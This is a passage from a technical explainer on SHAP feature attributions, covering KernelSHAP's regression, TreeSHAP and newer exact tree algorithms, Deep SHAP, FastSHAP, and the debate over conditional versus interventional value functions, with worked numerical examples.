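Step 3 uses the interventional value function, which draws absent features from the background data regardless of the values of the kept features. Lundberg and Lee define SHAP values with the conditional value function, which draws absent features from their distribution given those values. They reach step 3 by assuming that features are independent, which makes the two functions equal.

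For step 4, Covert and Lee give a formula:

φ = A⁻¹ × [ b − **1** × (**1**ᵀA⁻¹b − v(all) + v(none)) / (**1**ᵀA⁻¹**1**) ]

In this formula A is an n × n matrix, not the feature A. Its entry for features i and j is the share of sampled coalitions that contain both. Entry i of the vector b is the sum of v(S) − v(none) over the sampled coalitions that contain i, divided by the number of draws. The symbol **1** is a column of ones. The term A⁻¹b is the ordinary least-squares fit, and the rest of the formula adjusts it so that its entries add up to the required total.

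In the running example, suppose the sample consists only of A, B and AB. The regression minimizes (a − 4)² + (b − 2)² + (a + b − 12)², with c = 15 − a − b. The solution is a = 6, b = 4 and c = 5, whereas the Shapley values are 7, 5 and 3.

C has the largest error even though its marginal contribution is always 3. The sample contains no coalition with C, so the regression assigns C whatever remains after A and B. A and B add 4 and 2 on their own but 12 together, and the best fit assigns them 10 in total, which leaves 5 for C. Permutation sampling would avoid this error because a single random order gives C's contribution exactly.

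The matrix formula fails on this sample because a feature that never appears produces a row of zeros, which leaves the matrix without an inverse. Substituting c = 15 − a − b, as in the calculation above, avoids the problem. But some samples don't determine every feature's value. If the sample contains only C and AB, the fit gives C its correct value of 3 but doesn't determine how to divide the other 12 between A and B. With n features, the sample needs at least n − 1 different coalitions, and they must separate the features from one another.

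### How one evaluation informs every feature

Adding C alone to the sample of A, B and AB changes the three estimates to 6.4, 4.4 and 4.2, each closer to its Shapley value. The new evaluation involves only C, but the total is fixed, so lowering C's estimate leaves more for A and B.

In larger regressions, too, the features' estimates depend on one another. *L-Shapley and C-Shapley* (2018) describes the data as a table with one row per sampled coalition and one column per feature, containing a 1 where the feature is present. Each v(S) is a single observation of the sum of the values of the features in S. Changing one feature's estimate therefore changes how much the other features must account for in every coalition they share with it. In permutation sampling, by contrast, each value of v affects the estimates of at most two features.

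Maximum sample reuse also uses every v(S) to estimate every feature's Shapley value, but its main weakness is that its sampling error depends on the size of v itself. In the regression, sampling error comes only from the part of v that a sum of separate feature terms can't reproduce. If v has no interactions, such a sum fits it perfectly, so any sample that determines a unique solution gives the exact Shapley values. Adding 100 to every model output changes only the regression's constant.

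The random draws affect both the matrix and the vector in Covert and Lee's formula, which gives the estimator a small bias. They find that evaluating each coalition together with its complement reduces the variance.

### The algorithm in the SHAP package

The implementation in the SHAP package starts with coalitions of sizes 1 and n − 1, which carry the most weight per coalition, and continues inwards to 2 and n − 2 for as long as the budget covers every coalition of those sizes. It uses the rest of the budget on coalitions drawn at random from the remaining sizes. PlexusOne, which offers a version of the algorithm in the programming language Go, describes the same two phases and also evaluates the complement of each sampled coalition.

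According to the current SHAP documentation, the default number of evaluations is 2n + 2,048 for n features, or 2,088 for 20 features. Coalitions of 1, 2, 18 or 19 features make up only 420 of the million or so possible coalitions, but they carry 45% of the kernel's weight. The package can evaluate all of them and still have 1,668 evaluations left for coalitions of 3 to 17 features. With 100 background rows, one explanation takes about 209,000 runs of the model. At a thousand runs a second, that is three and a half minutes, compared with 29 hours for the exact calculation. To reduce the number of runs further, the documentation suggests replacing a large background dataset with a single reference row or a summary made by k-means, which groups similar rows together.

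For up to 11 features, the default budget covers every coalition, so random sampling is unnecessary. In an example from the documentation of shapiq, a Python package for Shapley values and interactions, the program also evaluates every coalition of five features, stopping after 32 of the 100 allowed evaluations. The R package kernelshap calculates exact values for up to eight features by default. With more features, it evaluates every coalition of the smallest and largest sizes and samples the others.

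The SHAP package can also add a *lasso* penalty to the regression. This penalty is proportional to the sum of the absolute values of the coefficients, and it pushes small ones to exactly zero. The package uses the lasso to select features, then refits the selected features without the penalty so that their coefficients aren't shrunk, a procedure statisticians call a *debiased lasso*.

In older versions, the default for this step was "auto", which applied the lasso only if the budget covered less than 20% of the coalitions. At the default budget, that meant 14 or more features. It used the Akaike information criterion, which balances a closer fit against fewer coefficients, to set how many features to keep. Since version 0.47.0, the default has been to keep ten features.

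This matters for models that rely on many inputs. If 20 features each add 1 to a prediction, each has a Shapley value of 1. A regression that keeps ten of them must still reach the total of 20, so those ten receive 2 each on average and the others receive zero. A larger sampling budget won't correct this error, because the selection causes it. Users who want the Shapley value of every feature need to turn the selection off. Alibi, a Python package that wraps SHAP's implementation, lists 0 and False as the settings that turn it off.

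### The experiments in the 2017 paper

Lundberg and Lee first compared KernelSHAP with Shapley sampling values and LIME on two decision trees. One tree used all 10 of its input features, and the other used only 3 out of 100. They explained a single input to each tree. They repeated the estimates 200 times at each number of model evaluations and plotted the 10th and 90th percentiles for one feature.

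KernelSHAP estimated Shapley values more accurately than Shapley sampling did with the same number of evaluations. LIME's estimates could differ considerably from the Shapley values. In the 2016 paper, which reports the same experiment for three features per tree, LIME reversed the direction of some effects in the tree with 10 features.

The LIME result supports the argument about weights, since more sampling doesn't remove the difference. The comparison with Shapley sampling is harder to interpret because KernelSHAP used the debiased lasso, which suits a tree that uses only 3 of its 100 features. Lundberg and Lee write that the improvement was greatest with this kind of penalty, so part of the advantage may come from selecting features and not from the Shapley kernel. The competing method also estimated each feature separately, which takes about twice as many model runs as following whole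 feature orders. The experiments tested only two trees, with one input each, so they can't show how often the regression would do better on other models.

The next two experiments tested whether people assign credit the way SHAP does. Lundberg and Lee recruited participants through Amazon Mechanical Turk, a marketplace for small online tasks. They showed 30 people a sickness score that was 5 if a patient had only a fever or only a cough, 2 if the patient had both, and 0 if the patient had neither, and asked them to divide the score of 2 between the two symptoms. A symptom adds 5 if it comes first and subtracts 3 if it comes second, so each symptom's Shapley value is the average of these, 1.

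Another 52 people read about three men who earned money according to the highest score any of them achieved. The men scored 5, 4 and 0, and together they received $5. The Shapley values are $3, $2 and $0. The second man receives $2 because he adds $4 if he joins before the first man and nothing if he joins after.

Lundberg and Lee found that people's answers agreed much more closely with SHAP than with LIME or DeepLIFT. However, they plotted only the most common answer, which doesn't show how many people disagreed with it. The sickness example is also an easy test, because any rule that treats the symptoms alike and divides the whole score gives each symptom 1, whether or not it uses Shapley's average. The second example is a harder test, since an equal split would be wrong, but it covers only one function and one set of scores.

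One of the NIPS reviewers argued that the paper's choice of examples favoured SHAP, and offered a different case. A unit in an image network may return zero unless its input closely matches a pattern. When the output is zero, a person might give every pixel a score of zero. SHAP can give positive scores to the pixels that resemble the pattern and negative scores to the others, even if the image is only noise. This counts against using human intuition as general evidence for SHAP values, though it doesn't make them wrong as Shapley values.

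The last experiment used a neural network trained to recognize handwritten digits from the MNIST dataset. Each method scored the pixels of an 8 by how strongly they supported "8" over "3". For each method, the researchers then masked the 20% of pixels that, by its scores, would do most to change the classification to 3, and measured the change in log odds (the logarithm of the ratio between the two digits' probabilities) over 20 random images. KernelSHAP and LIME each used 50,000 samples. The experiment included both the original DeepLIFT and a newer version that came closer to Shapley values.

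Lundberg and Lee conclude that better approximations of SHAP values identified the important pixels better. The submitted paper left LIME out of this test because LIME normally groups pixels into patches. A reviewer objected that KernelSHAP and LIME differ only in their weights, so Lundberg and Lee could have adapted their own code. The published version includes LIME with single pixels.

The methods still didn't explain the same quantity. Both versions of DeepLIFT explained a normalized form of the network's last linear layer, while KernelSHAP and LIME explained its final output. Differences between DeepLIFT and KernelSHAP could therefore come from the choice of output as well as from the method. Masking pixels is also close to what KernelSHAP does when it estimates v, so the test favours a method built on removing features. An MNIST image has 784 pixels, so 50,000 coalitions are a tiny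 fraction of the total, and there were no exact Shapley values to check the estimates against.

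## Trees, linear models and trained explainers (2018 to 2021)

KernelSHAP repeats its calculation for every prediction. At the SHAP package's default settings, explaining 1,000 rows of a 20-feature model against 100 background rows takes about 209 million model runs. Researchers have found two ways to avoid repeating this calculation. One uses the model's structure to compute Shapley values directly, which gives fast, exact methods for linear models and decision trees. The other trains a second model to output SHAP values, so that most of the computation happens once, in advance.

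### Linear models

A linear model has the form f(x) = b + Σ wⱼxⱼ, with one coefficient per feature. Averaging the outputs of a linear function gives the same result as putting in the average inputs, so the interventional value function is

v(S) = b + Σ wⱼxⱼ + Σ wⱼE[xⱼ]

where the first sum runs over the features in S, the second runs over the absent features, and E[xⱼ] is the mean of feature j in the background data. When feature i joins a coalition, its term changes from wᵢE[xᵢ] to wᵢxᵢ and every other term stays the same. Its marginal contribution is therefore equal for all coalitions, and no averaging is necessary:

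φⱼ = wⱼ(xⱼ − E[xⱼ])

If a price model adds 20,000 for each room and the average house has five rooms, the SHAP value of the room count is 40,000 for a house with seven rooms and −20,000 for a house with four.

Lundberg and Lee call this result Linear SHAP. They set the constant φ₀ to b, but φ₀ and the SHAP values add up to the prediction only if φ₀ is the average prediction, b + Σ wⱼE[xⱼ].

They also state that the formula assumes independent features, an assumption it needs only because they define SHAP values with the conditional value function. Suppose the model is 4a, and b always equals a in the data. The value of b then determines a, so the conditional value function splits the credit equally between the two features, while Linear SHAP gives all of it to a. Under the interventional value function, the formula is exact whether or not the features are independent.

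### How TreeSHAP follows coalitions down a tree

A decision tree sends a row through splits, each a yes-or-no test of one feature, until the row reaches a leaf that holds the output. Libraries such as XGBoost add up the outputs of hundreds of trees. Because Shapley values are additive, an algorithm can compute them for each tree separately and add the results.

The algorithm for doing this, TreeSHAP, first appeared in *Consistent feature attribution for tree ensembles* (2017). The 2018 version, *Consistent Individualized Feature Attribution for Tree Ensembles*, includes a small model of disease risk. Its tree splits first on fever and then, for patients with a fever, on cough. It predicts a risk of 80 for patients with both symptoms and 0 for everyone else. Half of the training patients had a fever, and half of those had a cough.

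TreeSHAP has its own rule for absent features. At a split on a feature in the coalition, it follows the branch that the patient's value selects. At a split on an absent feature, it follows both branches and weights each by the share of training rows that took it. For a patient with both symptoms, only the leaf worth 80 matters:

| Coalition | Weight reaching the leaf | v |
|---|---|---|
| none | 1/2 × 1/2 = 1/4 | 20 |
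| Fever | 1 × 1/2 = 1/2 | 40 |
| Cough | 1/2 × 1 = 1/2 | 40 |
| Fever and cough | 1 × 1 = 1 | 80 |

Each symptom adds 20 if it comes first and 40 if it comes second, so each has a SHAP value of 30.

An earlier method by Saabas follows the patient down the tree and credits each change in the average output to the feature at that split. Here the average goes from 20 to 40 to 80, so fever gets 20 and cough gets 40. This uses only a single order of the features, and it can produce perverse results. Suppose a new model adds 10 to the risk of anyone with a cough, and its tree splits on cough first, so the average goes from 25 to 50 to 90. Cough's credit falls from 40 to 25 even though cough now affects the output more, while its SHAP value rises from 30 to 35.

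Computing the table directly would require every coalition. TreeSHAP avoids this because a leaf's share of v is a product with one factor per feature on its path. Let zⱼ be the share of training rows that took the path's branch at the split on feature j, and let oⱼ be 1 if the row being explained takes that branch and 0 if it doesn't. A leaf with output u adds

u × Π oⱼ × Π zⱼ

to v(S), where the first product covers the features in S and the second covers the absent ones. When feature i joins, its factor changes from zᵢ to oᵢ and the others stay the same. Its marginal contribution is u(oᵢ − zᵢ) times the product of the other factors.

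Shapley's weights depend only on the size of a coalition. The algorithm therefore needs the total of these products for each size, not the product for each coalition. It works as follows:

1. Start at the root with a list containing the single number 1, for the coalition of size zero.
2. At a split on feature j, update the list. Leaving j out multiplies an entry by zⱼ and keeps its size. Including j multiplies it by oⱼ and moves it up one size. Add the results that have the same size.
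3. At a leaf, take one feature on the path and reverse its update, which leaves the totals for coalitions of the other features.
4. Average these totals within each size and then over the sizes. Multiply the result by u(oᵢ − zᵢ) and add it to the feature's SHAP value.
5. Repeat steps 3 and 4 for each feature on the path.

In the example, the list starts as [1], then becomes [1/2, 1] after the fever split and [1/4, 1, 1] after the cough split. The middle entry of the last list is the sum of the two weights of 1/2 in the table. Reversing the cough update restores [1/2, 1], whose entries average 3/4. Cough's value is 3/4 × 80 × (1 − 1/2) = 30, as before.

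Features that aren't on the path are null players for that leaf, so the algorithm can ignore them. If a path splits on the same feature twice, TreeSHAP reverses the first update, multiplies the two shares and applies the combined update. Lundberg and colleagues checked the implementation against direct calculation on thousands of random models with fewer than 15 features.

With T trees, at most L leaves per tree and n features, direct calculation takes a number of steps proportional to TLn2ⁿ. TreeSHAP gives a result without sampling error in a number of steps proportional to TLD², where D is the depth of the deepest tree. Each leaf has up to D features to remove, and each removal takes up to D steps. The 2018 paper reports explaining a prediction from 1,000 trees of depth 10 with 100 features in 0.08 seconds. For that model, n and D² are both 100, so TreeSHAP reduces the number of steps by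 a factor of 2¹⁰⁰, or about 10³⁰.

TreeSHAP can also separate an interaction from the features' individual effects. Cough adds 40 when fever is present and 20 when it is absent, so the interaction is 20. The 2018 paper assigns half of this to each symptom as a *SHAP interaction value*, which leaves each with a main effect of 20. TreeSHAP runs twice for every feature, once with the feature fixed as present and once with it fixed as absent. For a kidney-disease dataset with 333 features, Lundberg and colleagues estimate that model-agnostic sampling would have taken almost two days of processor time for ordinary SHAP values and more than three years for interaction values.

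### Path-dependent and interventional TreeSHAP

The version above is *path-dependent* TreeSHAP. Its designers meant it to use the conditional value function, but *On marginal feature attributions of tree-based models* (2023) describes its approximation as imperfect. The problem appears when the symptoms are correlated. Suppose the tree is the same as before and, out of 100 patients, 40 have both symptoms, 10 have only a fever, 10 have only a cough and 40 have neither.

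| | Path-dependent | Conditional | Interventional |
|---|---|---|---|
| v(none) | 32 | 32 | 32 |
| v(Fever) | 64 | 64 | 40 |
| v(Cough) | 40 | 64 | 40 |
| v(both) | 80 | 80 | 80 |
| SHAP value of fever | 36 | 24 | 24 |
| SHAP value of cough | 12 | 24 | 24 |

When only the fever is known, path-dependent TreeSHAP uses the share of fever patients who cough, 40 out of 50, which is correct for the conditional value function. When only the cough is known, it reaches the fever split first and uses the share of all patients who have a fever, 50 out of 100. It should use the share of coughing patients who have a fever, which is 40 out of 50.

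The two symptoms play identical roles in the model and in the data, yet fever gets three times as much credit. If the tree split on cough first, each patient's predicted risk would stay the same, but the two symptoms' values would swap. Wettenstein, Mitchell and Yu (2026), in *Quadrature-TreeSHAP*, acknowledge that path-dependent TreeSHAP can explain equivalent trees differently, but say it remains the most widely used version because it is efficient.

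*Interventional* TreeSHAP compares the row being explained with one background row at a time. If both rows go the same way at a split, the split doesn't depend on the coalition. Otherwise, the algorithm follows both branches and records whether the feature must be present or absent to take each one. A coalition reaches a leaf only if it includes all P features that must be present and none of the Q features that must be absent.

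In a random order, a feature that must be present adds the leaf's output u if it arrives after the other P − 1 and before all Q. This happens with probability (P − 1)! Q! / (P + Q)!, so the feature's share of the leaf is u times that probability. By similar reasoning, each feature that must be absent gets a share of −u × P! (Q − 1)! / (P + Q)!.

*From Decision Trees to Boolean Logic* (Nadel and Wettenstein, 2025) gives the example of a 35-year-old patient with a sugar level of 60 and a background row for a 60-year-old with a level of 80. A leaf worth 4 requires an age below 55, a sugar level of at least 75 and a cholesterol level below 210. Both people meet the cholesterol condition, so the leaf is reached only when age is present (taken from the patient) and sugar is absent (taken from the background row). The leaf contributes 2 to age, −2 to sugar and nothing to cholesterol.

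The interventional version takes a number of steps proportional to TRL, where R is the number of background rows. The SHAP documentation recommends 100 to 1,000 background rows, so for trees of depth 10 the interventional version takes roughly one to ten times as many steps as the path-dependent one. *On marginal feature attributions of tree-based models* reports that the package used the interventional version by default.

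### Faster exact algorithms for trees

*Linear TreeShap* (2022) later reduced the D² in the path-dependent method's running time to D, the tree depth, by treating the list of sizes as the coefficients of a polynomial. Yang's Fast TreeSHAP v2, published the same year, also takes LD steps per row, but its preparation takes time and memory that double with each level of depth. According to Wettenstein and colleagues, Linear TreeShap is numerically unstable.

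The newest path-dependent algorithms use a different formula for the Shapley value. Each feature gets a random arrival time between 0 and 1, which puts the features in a random order. If feature i arrives at time p, each other feature is already present with probability p. The Shapley value of feature i is therefore its expected marginal contribution at time p, averaged over p from 0 to 1.

In the original disease tree, cough adds 20 if fever is absent and 40 if it is present, so its expected contribution at time p is 20 + 20p. The average of this function over p from 0 to 1 is 30, and evaluating it only at p = 1/2 gives the same answer because it is a straight line.

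For a path with d distinct features, the function is a polynomial of degree d − 1. Gauss-Legendre quadrature, a standard rule for choosing evaluation points, integrates it exactly with d/2 points, rounded up. *TreeGrad-Ranker* (2026) computes Shapley values for trees from this integral. *QuadraSHAP* (2026) also applies quadrature to the product of factors at each leaf, and the number of points it needs doesn't depend on the total number of features.

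Wettenstein and colleagues use eight points for every tree, which is exact for paths with up to 16 distinct features. In their tests on deeper trees, including a model with paths of up to 48 distinct features, the error was too small to show in single-precision numbers.

They compared their implementation with XGBoost's TreeSHAP on 12 models, explaining 1,000 rows per model. It was faster on all 12, with speedups from 1.06 to 10.59 times and a median of 3.84. The largest gain was on a model with trees up to 52 levels deep, where the time fell from 8.3 to 0.8 seconds. It computed pairwise interactions 4 to 58 times as fast on a CPU, but on a GPU it was slower than the existing method in three of 11 tests. XGBoost's maintainers have merged the CPU version for the release after 3.2.0.

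The main obstacle for the interventional version is the number of pairs of explained and background rows. Nadel and Wettenstein's algorithm, WOODELF, records which splits each row satisfies on the path to each leaf, and processes rows with the same pattern together. On data with 127 features, they explained 3 million rows against 5 million background rows, or 15 trillion pairs, in 162 seconds on an ordinary processor and 16 seconds on a graphics processor. They reported 44 minutes for the best earlier method on any hardware.

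The number of possible patterns doubles with each level of depth, so WOODELF suits shallow trees. *WOODELF-HD* (2026) is a version for deep ones.

### When exact SHAP values are out of reach

In 2021, Van den Broeck and others proved three results about the conditional value function and showed how much these fast methods depend on the model and the data distribution.

If the features are independent, computing SHAP values is as hard as computing the model's average output. One direction of this equivalence follows from efficiency, the property that SHAP values add up to the prediction minus the average output. A fast method for SHAP values would therefore also give the average. The average is easy to compute for linear models and trees, but intractable for logistic regression, which passes a linear function through an S-shaped curve to get a probability. Linear SHAP can still explain the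 log odds of the same model exactly, because they are linear in the features.

If the features are dependent, computing SHAP values can be intractable even for trivial classifiers, including ones that depend on a single feature. This is true for naive Bayes distributions, in which the features are independent within each class. The computation is also intractable when the conditional distribution comes directly from the rows of a dataset.

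A tree with one split depends on a single feature, so a fast exact algorithm for conditional SHAP values is unlikely to exist even for trees. TreeSHAP is fast because it computes exact Shapley values for value functions that are easier to compute.

Nadel and Wettenstein describe the computation as #P-hard for neural networks, meaning at least as hard as counting all the solutions to any problem in NP. This describes the worst case, and some special types of model have exact methods. *Exactly Computing do-Shapley Values* (2026) lists Gaussian processes and graph neural networks as examples.

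### Deep SHAP

For ordinary neural networks, Lundberg and Lee proposed an approximation called Deep SHAP. A network consists of simple components, such as weighted sums, maximums and functions of a single input, whose Shapley values are easy to compute. Deep SHAP divides each component's SHAP values by the changes in its inputs to get multipliers, then combines these backwards through the layers, as DeepLIFT does.

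Deep SHAP can return wrong Shapley values even when the values for each component of the network are exact. Consider a network that computes x₁ − x₂ and returns the result if it is positive and zero otherwise. For the input (2, 1) and a reference of (0, 0), the output rises from 0 to 1. The subtraction assigns 2 to x₁ and −1 to x₂, and the second step has a multiplier of 1, so Deep SHAP returns 2 and −1. The correct Shapley values are 1.5 and −0.5. They differ because when x₁ is absent, the output is zero with or without x₂, and Deep SHAP does not account for this.

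### Training a network to output SHAP values

*FastSHAP* (Jethani, Sudarshan and colleagues, 2021) trains a second network, the *explainer*, to take a row and return an estimated SHAP value for every feature. This approach is called *amortized* explanation because it spreads the computation used in training over all later predictions.

The obvious way to train an explainer is to show it many rows with their correct SHAP values, but these are what one can't afford to compute. FastSHAP instead uses the KernelSHAP regression as its training loss:

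loss = average of [ vₓ(S) − vₓ(none) − Σ φᵢ(x) ]²

Here vₓ is the value function for row x, φᵢ(x) is the explainer's estimate for feature i, and the sum runs over the features in S. The average is taken over rows drawn from the training data and coalitions drawn with probabilities proportional to the Shapley kernel. For a classifier, the average is also over the classes.

KernelSHAP minimizes this expression for one row by choosing n numbers, while FastSHAP adjusts the weights of one network to minimize it over all rows together. For each row, the SHAP values give the smallest loss among estimates with the correct total, so a sufficiently flexible explainer with perfect training would output exact SHAP values for every row. In practice the network only approximates them, but what it learns from one row can help it explain similar ones.

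The argument requires estimates that satisfy efficiency. FastSHAP enforces this by computing how far the estimates fall short of the required total and adding an equal part of the gap to each:

φᵢ + [ v(all) − v(none) − Σ φⱼ ] / n

Suppose the explainer returns 6, 5 and 1 in the running example, where the SHAP values are 7, 5 and 3. These add up to 12 instead of 15, so the correction adds 1 to each and gives 7, 6 and 2. The total squared error falls from 5 to 2. Jethani and colleagues prove that the correction never increases this error.

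They also tested when to apply the correction. On census data, the average distance from the reference SHAP values was 0.050 without it, 0.041 when it was applied only after training, and 0.023 when it was applied both during and after training. Penalizing an incorrect total was less effective.

A single coalition gives little information about a row's SHAP values, so the training signal is noisy. In the tabular experiments, Jethani and colleagues drew 32 to 64 coalitions per row and paired each one with its complement, which reduced the error. By default, they compute v with a second network trained to reproduce the model's output from partial inputs. This network approximates the conditional value function and needs only one run per coalition.

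### What the FastSHAP experiments measured

The first experiments used four tabular datasets with 12 to 96 features. Jethani and colleagues ran KernelSHAP until it converged and used the results as the reference. They then counted how many model evaluations other estimators needed to match the accuracy of one pass through the explainer. These are the results for the news, census and bankruptcy datasets:

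| Estimator | Evaluations needed per prediction |
|---|---|
| KernelSHAP | 1,200 to 2,000 |
| KernelSHAP with complements | 250 to 1,000 |
| Permutation sampling | 300 to 1,000 |
| Permutation sampling with reversed orders | 200 to 500 |

The comparison was repeated on the fourth dataset with three value functions, and the other estimators needed between 200 and nearly 1,000 evaluations. FastSHAP's advantage therefore doesn't depend on a particular rule for absent features.

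FastSHAP's accuracy is fixed once training ends, and the table shows that a few hundred evaluations of a good sampling method can match it. A user who needs a more accurate estimate for one prediction can run KernelSHAP with more evaluations, but running FastSHAP's trained explainer again returns the same estimate. For the census data, which has 12 features, 4,096 evaluations would give the exact Shapley values.

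The second set of experiments used two photograph collections, CIFAR-10 and Imagenette, with each image divided into 196 patches. Exact SHAP values were infeasible to compute, so Jethani and colleagues measured how quickly a classifier's accuracy fell when they removed the highest-scoring patches and how quickly it rose when they added them. FastSHAP had the best results for removal. On CIFAR-10, its average accuracy during removal, where lower is better, was 0.42, compared with 0.54 for KernelSHAP with the same value function. KernelSHAP did better when they added patches, with 0.86 against FastSHAP's 0.78.

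These tests measure whether an explanation finds useful parts of an image, not how close its scores are to SHAP values. FastSHAP also ran without the efficiency correction on images, so its scores weren't guaranteed to add up to the correct total.

### When training pays for itself

An explainer saves time overall once the number of predictions to explain exceeds its training time divided by the time it saves per prediction. Jethani and colleagues report the times in minutes, and the last two rows are calculated from them.

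| | CIFAR-10 | Imagenette |
|---|---|---|
| Training FastSHAP | 693.57 | 146.49 |
| Explaining 1,000 images with FastSHAP | 0.04 | 0.04 |
| Explaining 1,000 images with KernelSHAP | 453.69 | 1,089.50 |
| Explaining 1,000 images with Deep SHAP | 5.39 | 6.01 |
| Break-even against KernelSHAP | about 1,530 images | about 135 images |
| Break-even against Deep SHAP | about 130,000 images | about 24,500 images |

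Anyone who wants to explain a whole dataset will soon save computation by training an explainer instead of running KernelSHAP. Halving KernelSHAP's budget would roughly double the number of images needed before training saves computation. Retraining the original model also changes the values that the explainer has to learn, so if the model's owners update it often, training an explainer may never save computation.

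### Explainers for weighted Shapley values

*FW-Shapley* (Panda, Tandon and Balasubramanian, 2025) extends FastSHAP to weighted Shapley values, which give some coalition sizes more weight than others. These values satisfy symmetry, additivity and the null-player property, but not efficiency. The explainer has the same form as FastSHAP's, and both took 1.42 seconds to explain 1,000 images.

Panda and colleagues report that FW-Shapley scored 27% higher than FastSHAP on average when they added the most important pixels first. FW-Shapley estimates a different quantity from SHAP values, so this result doesn't make it a better estimator of them. The proof that its regression returns weighted Shapley values is approximate, because it treats the weights of neighbouring coalition sizes as nearly equal. Under the paper's most uneven settings, these weights can differ by a factor of 16 at one end of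 the range.

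## The dispute over how to remove a feature (2019 to 2026)

A better estimator gives results closer to the Shapley values of v, but that doesn't help if v is the wrong function. In 2019, several research groups pointed out that SHAP had more than one v, and that the choice between them could change which features a model appeared to rely on.

The disagreement starts in the 2017 paper, which defines SHAP values with the conditional value function, although KernelSHAP normally uses the interventional one. The two are equal when the features are independent. Lundberg and Lee simplify further by noting that if the model is also linear, a single reference row of feature averages gives the same result. Real features are seldom independent and most models worth explaining aren't linear, so each simplification can change the quantity the estimator approximates.

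### Three definitions and one example

In this table, x is the row to explain, X is a row drawn at random from the data, and r is a fixed reference row.

| Value function | v(S) | Source of the absent features |
|---|---|---|
| Baseline | f(x in S, r elsewhere) | One reference row |
| Interventional | average of f(x in S, X elsewhere) | Any row of the data |
| Conditional | average of f(X), given that X = x in S | Only rows that match x in S |

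Janzing, Minorics and Blöbaum (2019), in *Feature relevance quantification in explainable AI*, give an example that distinguishes the last two. Two features are always equal, with both 0 in half of the rows and 1 in the other half. The model is f = x₁, so it ignores the second feature. The row to explain is (1, 1), and the baseline column uses (0, 0) as its reference row.

| | Baseline | Interventional | Conditional |
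|---|---|---|---|
| v(none) | 0 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| v(X₁) | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| v(X₂) | 0 | 0.5 | 1 |
| v(both) | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| SHAP value of X₁ | 1 | 0.5 | 0.25 |
| SHAP value of X₂ | 0 | 0 | 0.25 |

The interventional and conditional columns differ only in v(X₂). The interventional version takes X₁ from a random row, where it is 0 half the time, so knowing X₂ doesn't change the average prediction. The conditional version uses only rows where X₂ is 1, and in those rows X₁ is always 1. In the conditional version, X₂ therefore adds 0.5 if it joins first and nothing if it joins second, which averages to 0.25.

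With (1, 1) as the reference row, both baseline values would be zero. Averaging the results for the two possible reference rows gives the interventional values of 0.5 and 0. Merrick and Taly point out that the conditional version doesn't decompose this way, because the rows it averages over change with the coalition.

They also compare the versions on the hiring data described earlier, in which 90% of the applicants are male and every good lifter is a man. One model recommends every man and ignores lifting. For a man who lifts well, the interventional values are 0.10 for being male and 0 for lifting, while the conditional values are 0.05 for each. A reader of the conditional values might wrongly conclude that the model gives ability and sex equal weight.

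### The causal argument for interventional values

Janzing and colleagues base their argument on the difference between observing a feature's value and setting it. Suppose a hidden common cause influences three features. Observing the first changes what one should expect of the other two, so the average output reflects both the first feature's value and the changed expectations for the others. Setting the first to the same value does not change the other two, so any change in the average output is due to the first alone.

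A model's features usually do depend on one another, and nobody can set an applicant's age. Janzing and colleagues therefore separate the features of the real person from the numbers that enter the program. Anyone can change one of those numbers without changing the rest. The numbers cause the output, and this is the only causal fact that the argument needs. In the notation of Judea Pearl, whose do-operator marks a variable that someone has set,

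E[ Y | do(X = x in S) ] = average of f(x in S, X elsewhere)

where Y is the model's output. The right-hand side is the interventional value function. It breaks the dependence between the kept features and the absent ones, but the absent features still come from a single row and so keep their dependence on one another.

Janzing and colleagues conclude that what Lundberg and Lee used as an approximation is the right definition, and that estimating the conditional version more accurately makes SHAP worse.

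The main practical advantage is that a feature the model never uses gets zero. The conditional version doesn't guarantee this, as Sundararajan and Najmi's *The many Shapley values for model explanation* shows with a linear model of diabetes progression. The model has ten features, but its fitting method set seven of the coefficients to zero. Conditional SHAP gave all seven some credit. Sundararajan and Najmi note that, in an audit, a conditional explanation may suggest that a lender's model uses a forbidden feature when it doesn't.

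Sundararajan and Najmi also criticize the interventional version. Suppose a model adds two independent features, each of which is 1 or 2, and the row to explain is (2, 2). If the first feature is 2 in 90% of the rows and the second in 50%, their SHAP values are 0.1 and 0.5, although the model treats them identically. Sundararajan and Najmi see this as a failure of symmetry and prefer the baseline version, which gives both features a SHAP value of 1 when the reference row is (1, 1). Janzing and colleagues reply that the result is reasonable because SHAP explains why a prediction differs from the average, and a feature whose value is further from its own average contributes more to that difference.

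The two positions are compatible because they involve different comparisons. Merrick and Taly suggest reading every such explanation as a contrast between the row and its reference rows, and choosing reference rows that suit the question.

### The case for conditional values

Aas, Jullum and Løland (2019), in *Explaining individual predictions when features are dependent*, take v(S) to represent the model's prediction when one knows only the features in S. The conditional average is the guess at that prediction with the smallest expected squared error. In the two-feature example, someone who knows that X₂ is 1 can be certain the model will return 1. The interventional v(X₂) is only 0.5, because half of the rows it averages over combine X₂ = 1 with X₁ = 0, which never happens.

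"Explaining Individual Predictions When Features Are Dependent" (2019) argues that features are very rarely independent in real data, so KernelSHAP's approximation, which assumes independence, can be badly wrong even for a linear model. The paper keeps KernelSHAP's regression and replaces only the step that fills in absent features.

This step is hard because it requires the distribution of the absent features for every coalition. Aas and colleagues propose four ways to estimate that distribution and provide them in the R package shapr.

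The first treats the features as jointly Gaussian, so their means and covariances determine every conditional distribution. Suppose two features each have mean 0 and variance 1, their correlation is 0.9, and the first feature has the value 2. The method then draws the second feature from a normal distribution with mean 1.8 and variance 0.19, whereas the interventional version would use mean 0 and variance 1. If the model is f = x₁ and the row is (2, 2), the interventional SHAP values are 2 and 0, and the conditional ones are 1.1 and 0.9. The unused feature's conditional value equals the correlation in this example, so it shrinks to zero as the features become independent.

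The second method, called a Gaussian copula, is for features that aren't Gaussian. It converts each feature to a Gaussian scale according to its rank in the data, samples on that scale, and converts the results back.

The third makes no assumption about the shape of the distribution. It measures the distance D between the row to explain and each training row, using only the features in S, and gives the training row the weight

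exp( −D² / 2σ² )

The model then runs on each training row with the kept features replaced by their values from the row being explained, and v(S) is the weighted average of the outputs. σ controls how quickly a training row's weight falls with distance. With σ = 0.1, a row at distance 0.1 has a weight of 0.61, and one at distance 0.3 has a weight of 0.01. When σ is small, the average depends mostly on a few similar rows, which gives low bias but high variance. As σ grows, the weights approach equality and the method approaches ordinary KernelSHAP.

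The third method works best for small coalitions, because few training rows are close to x in many features at once. The fourth method uses the third for coalitions of up to three features and one of the first two for larger ones.

Aas and colleagues tested these methods on simulated data, for which they could calculate the conditional SHAP values numerically. With three Gaussian features and a linear model, ordinary KernelSHAP did well when the features were independent, but all the new methods beat it once the correlation exceeded 0.05.

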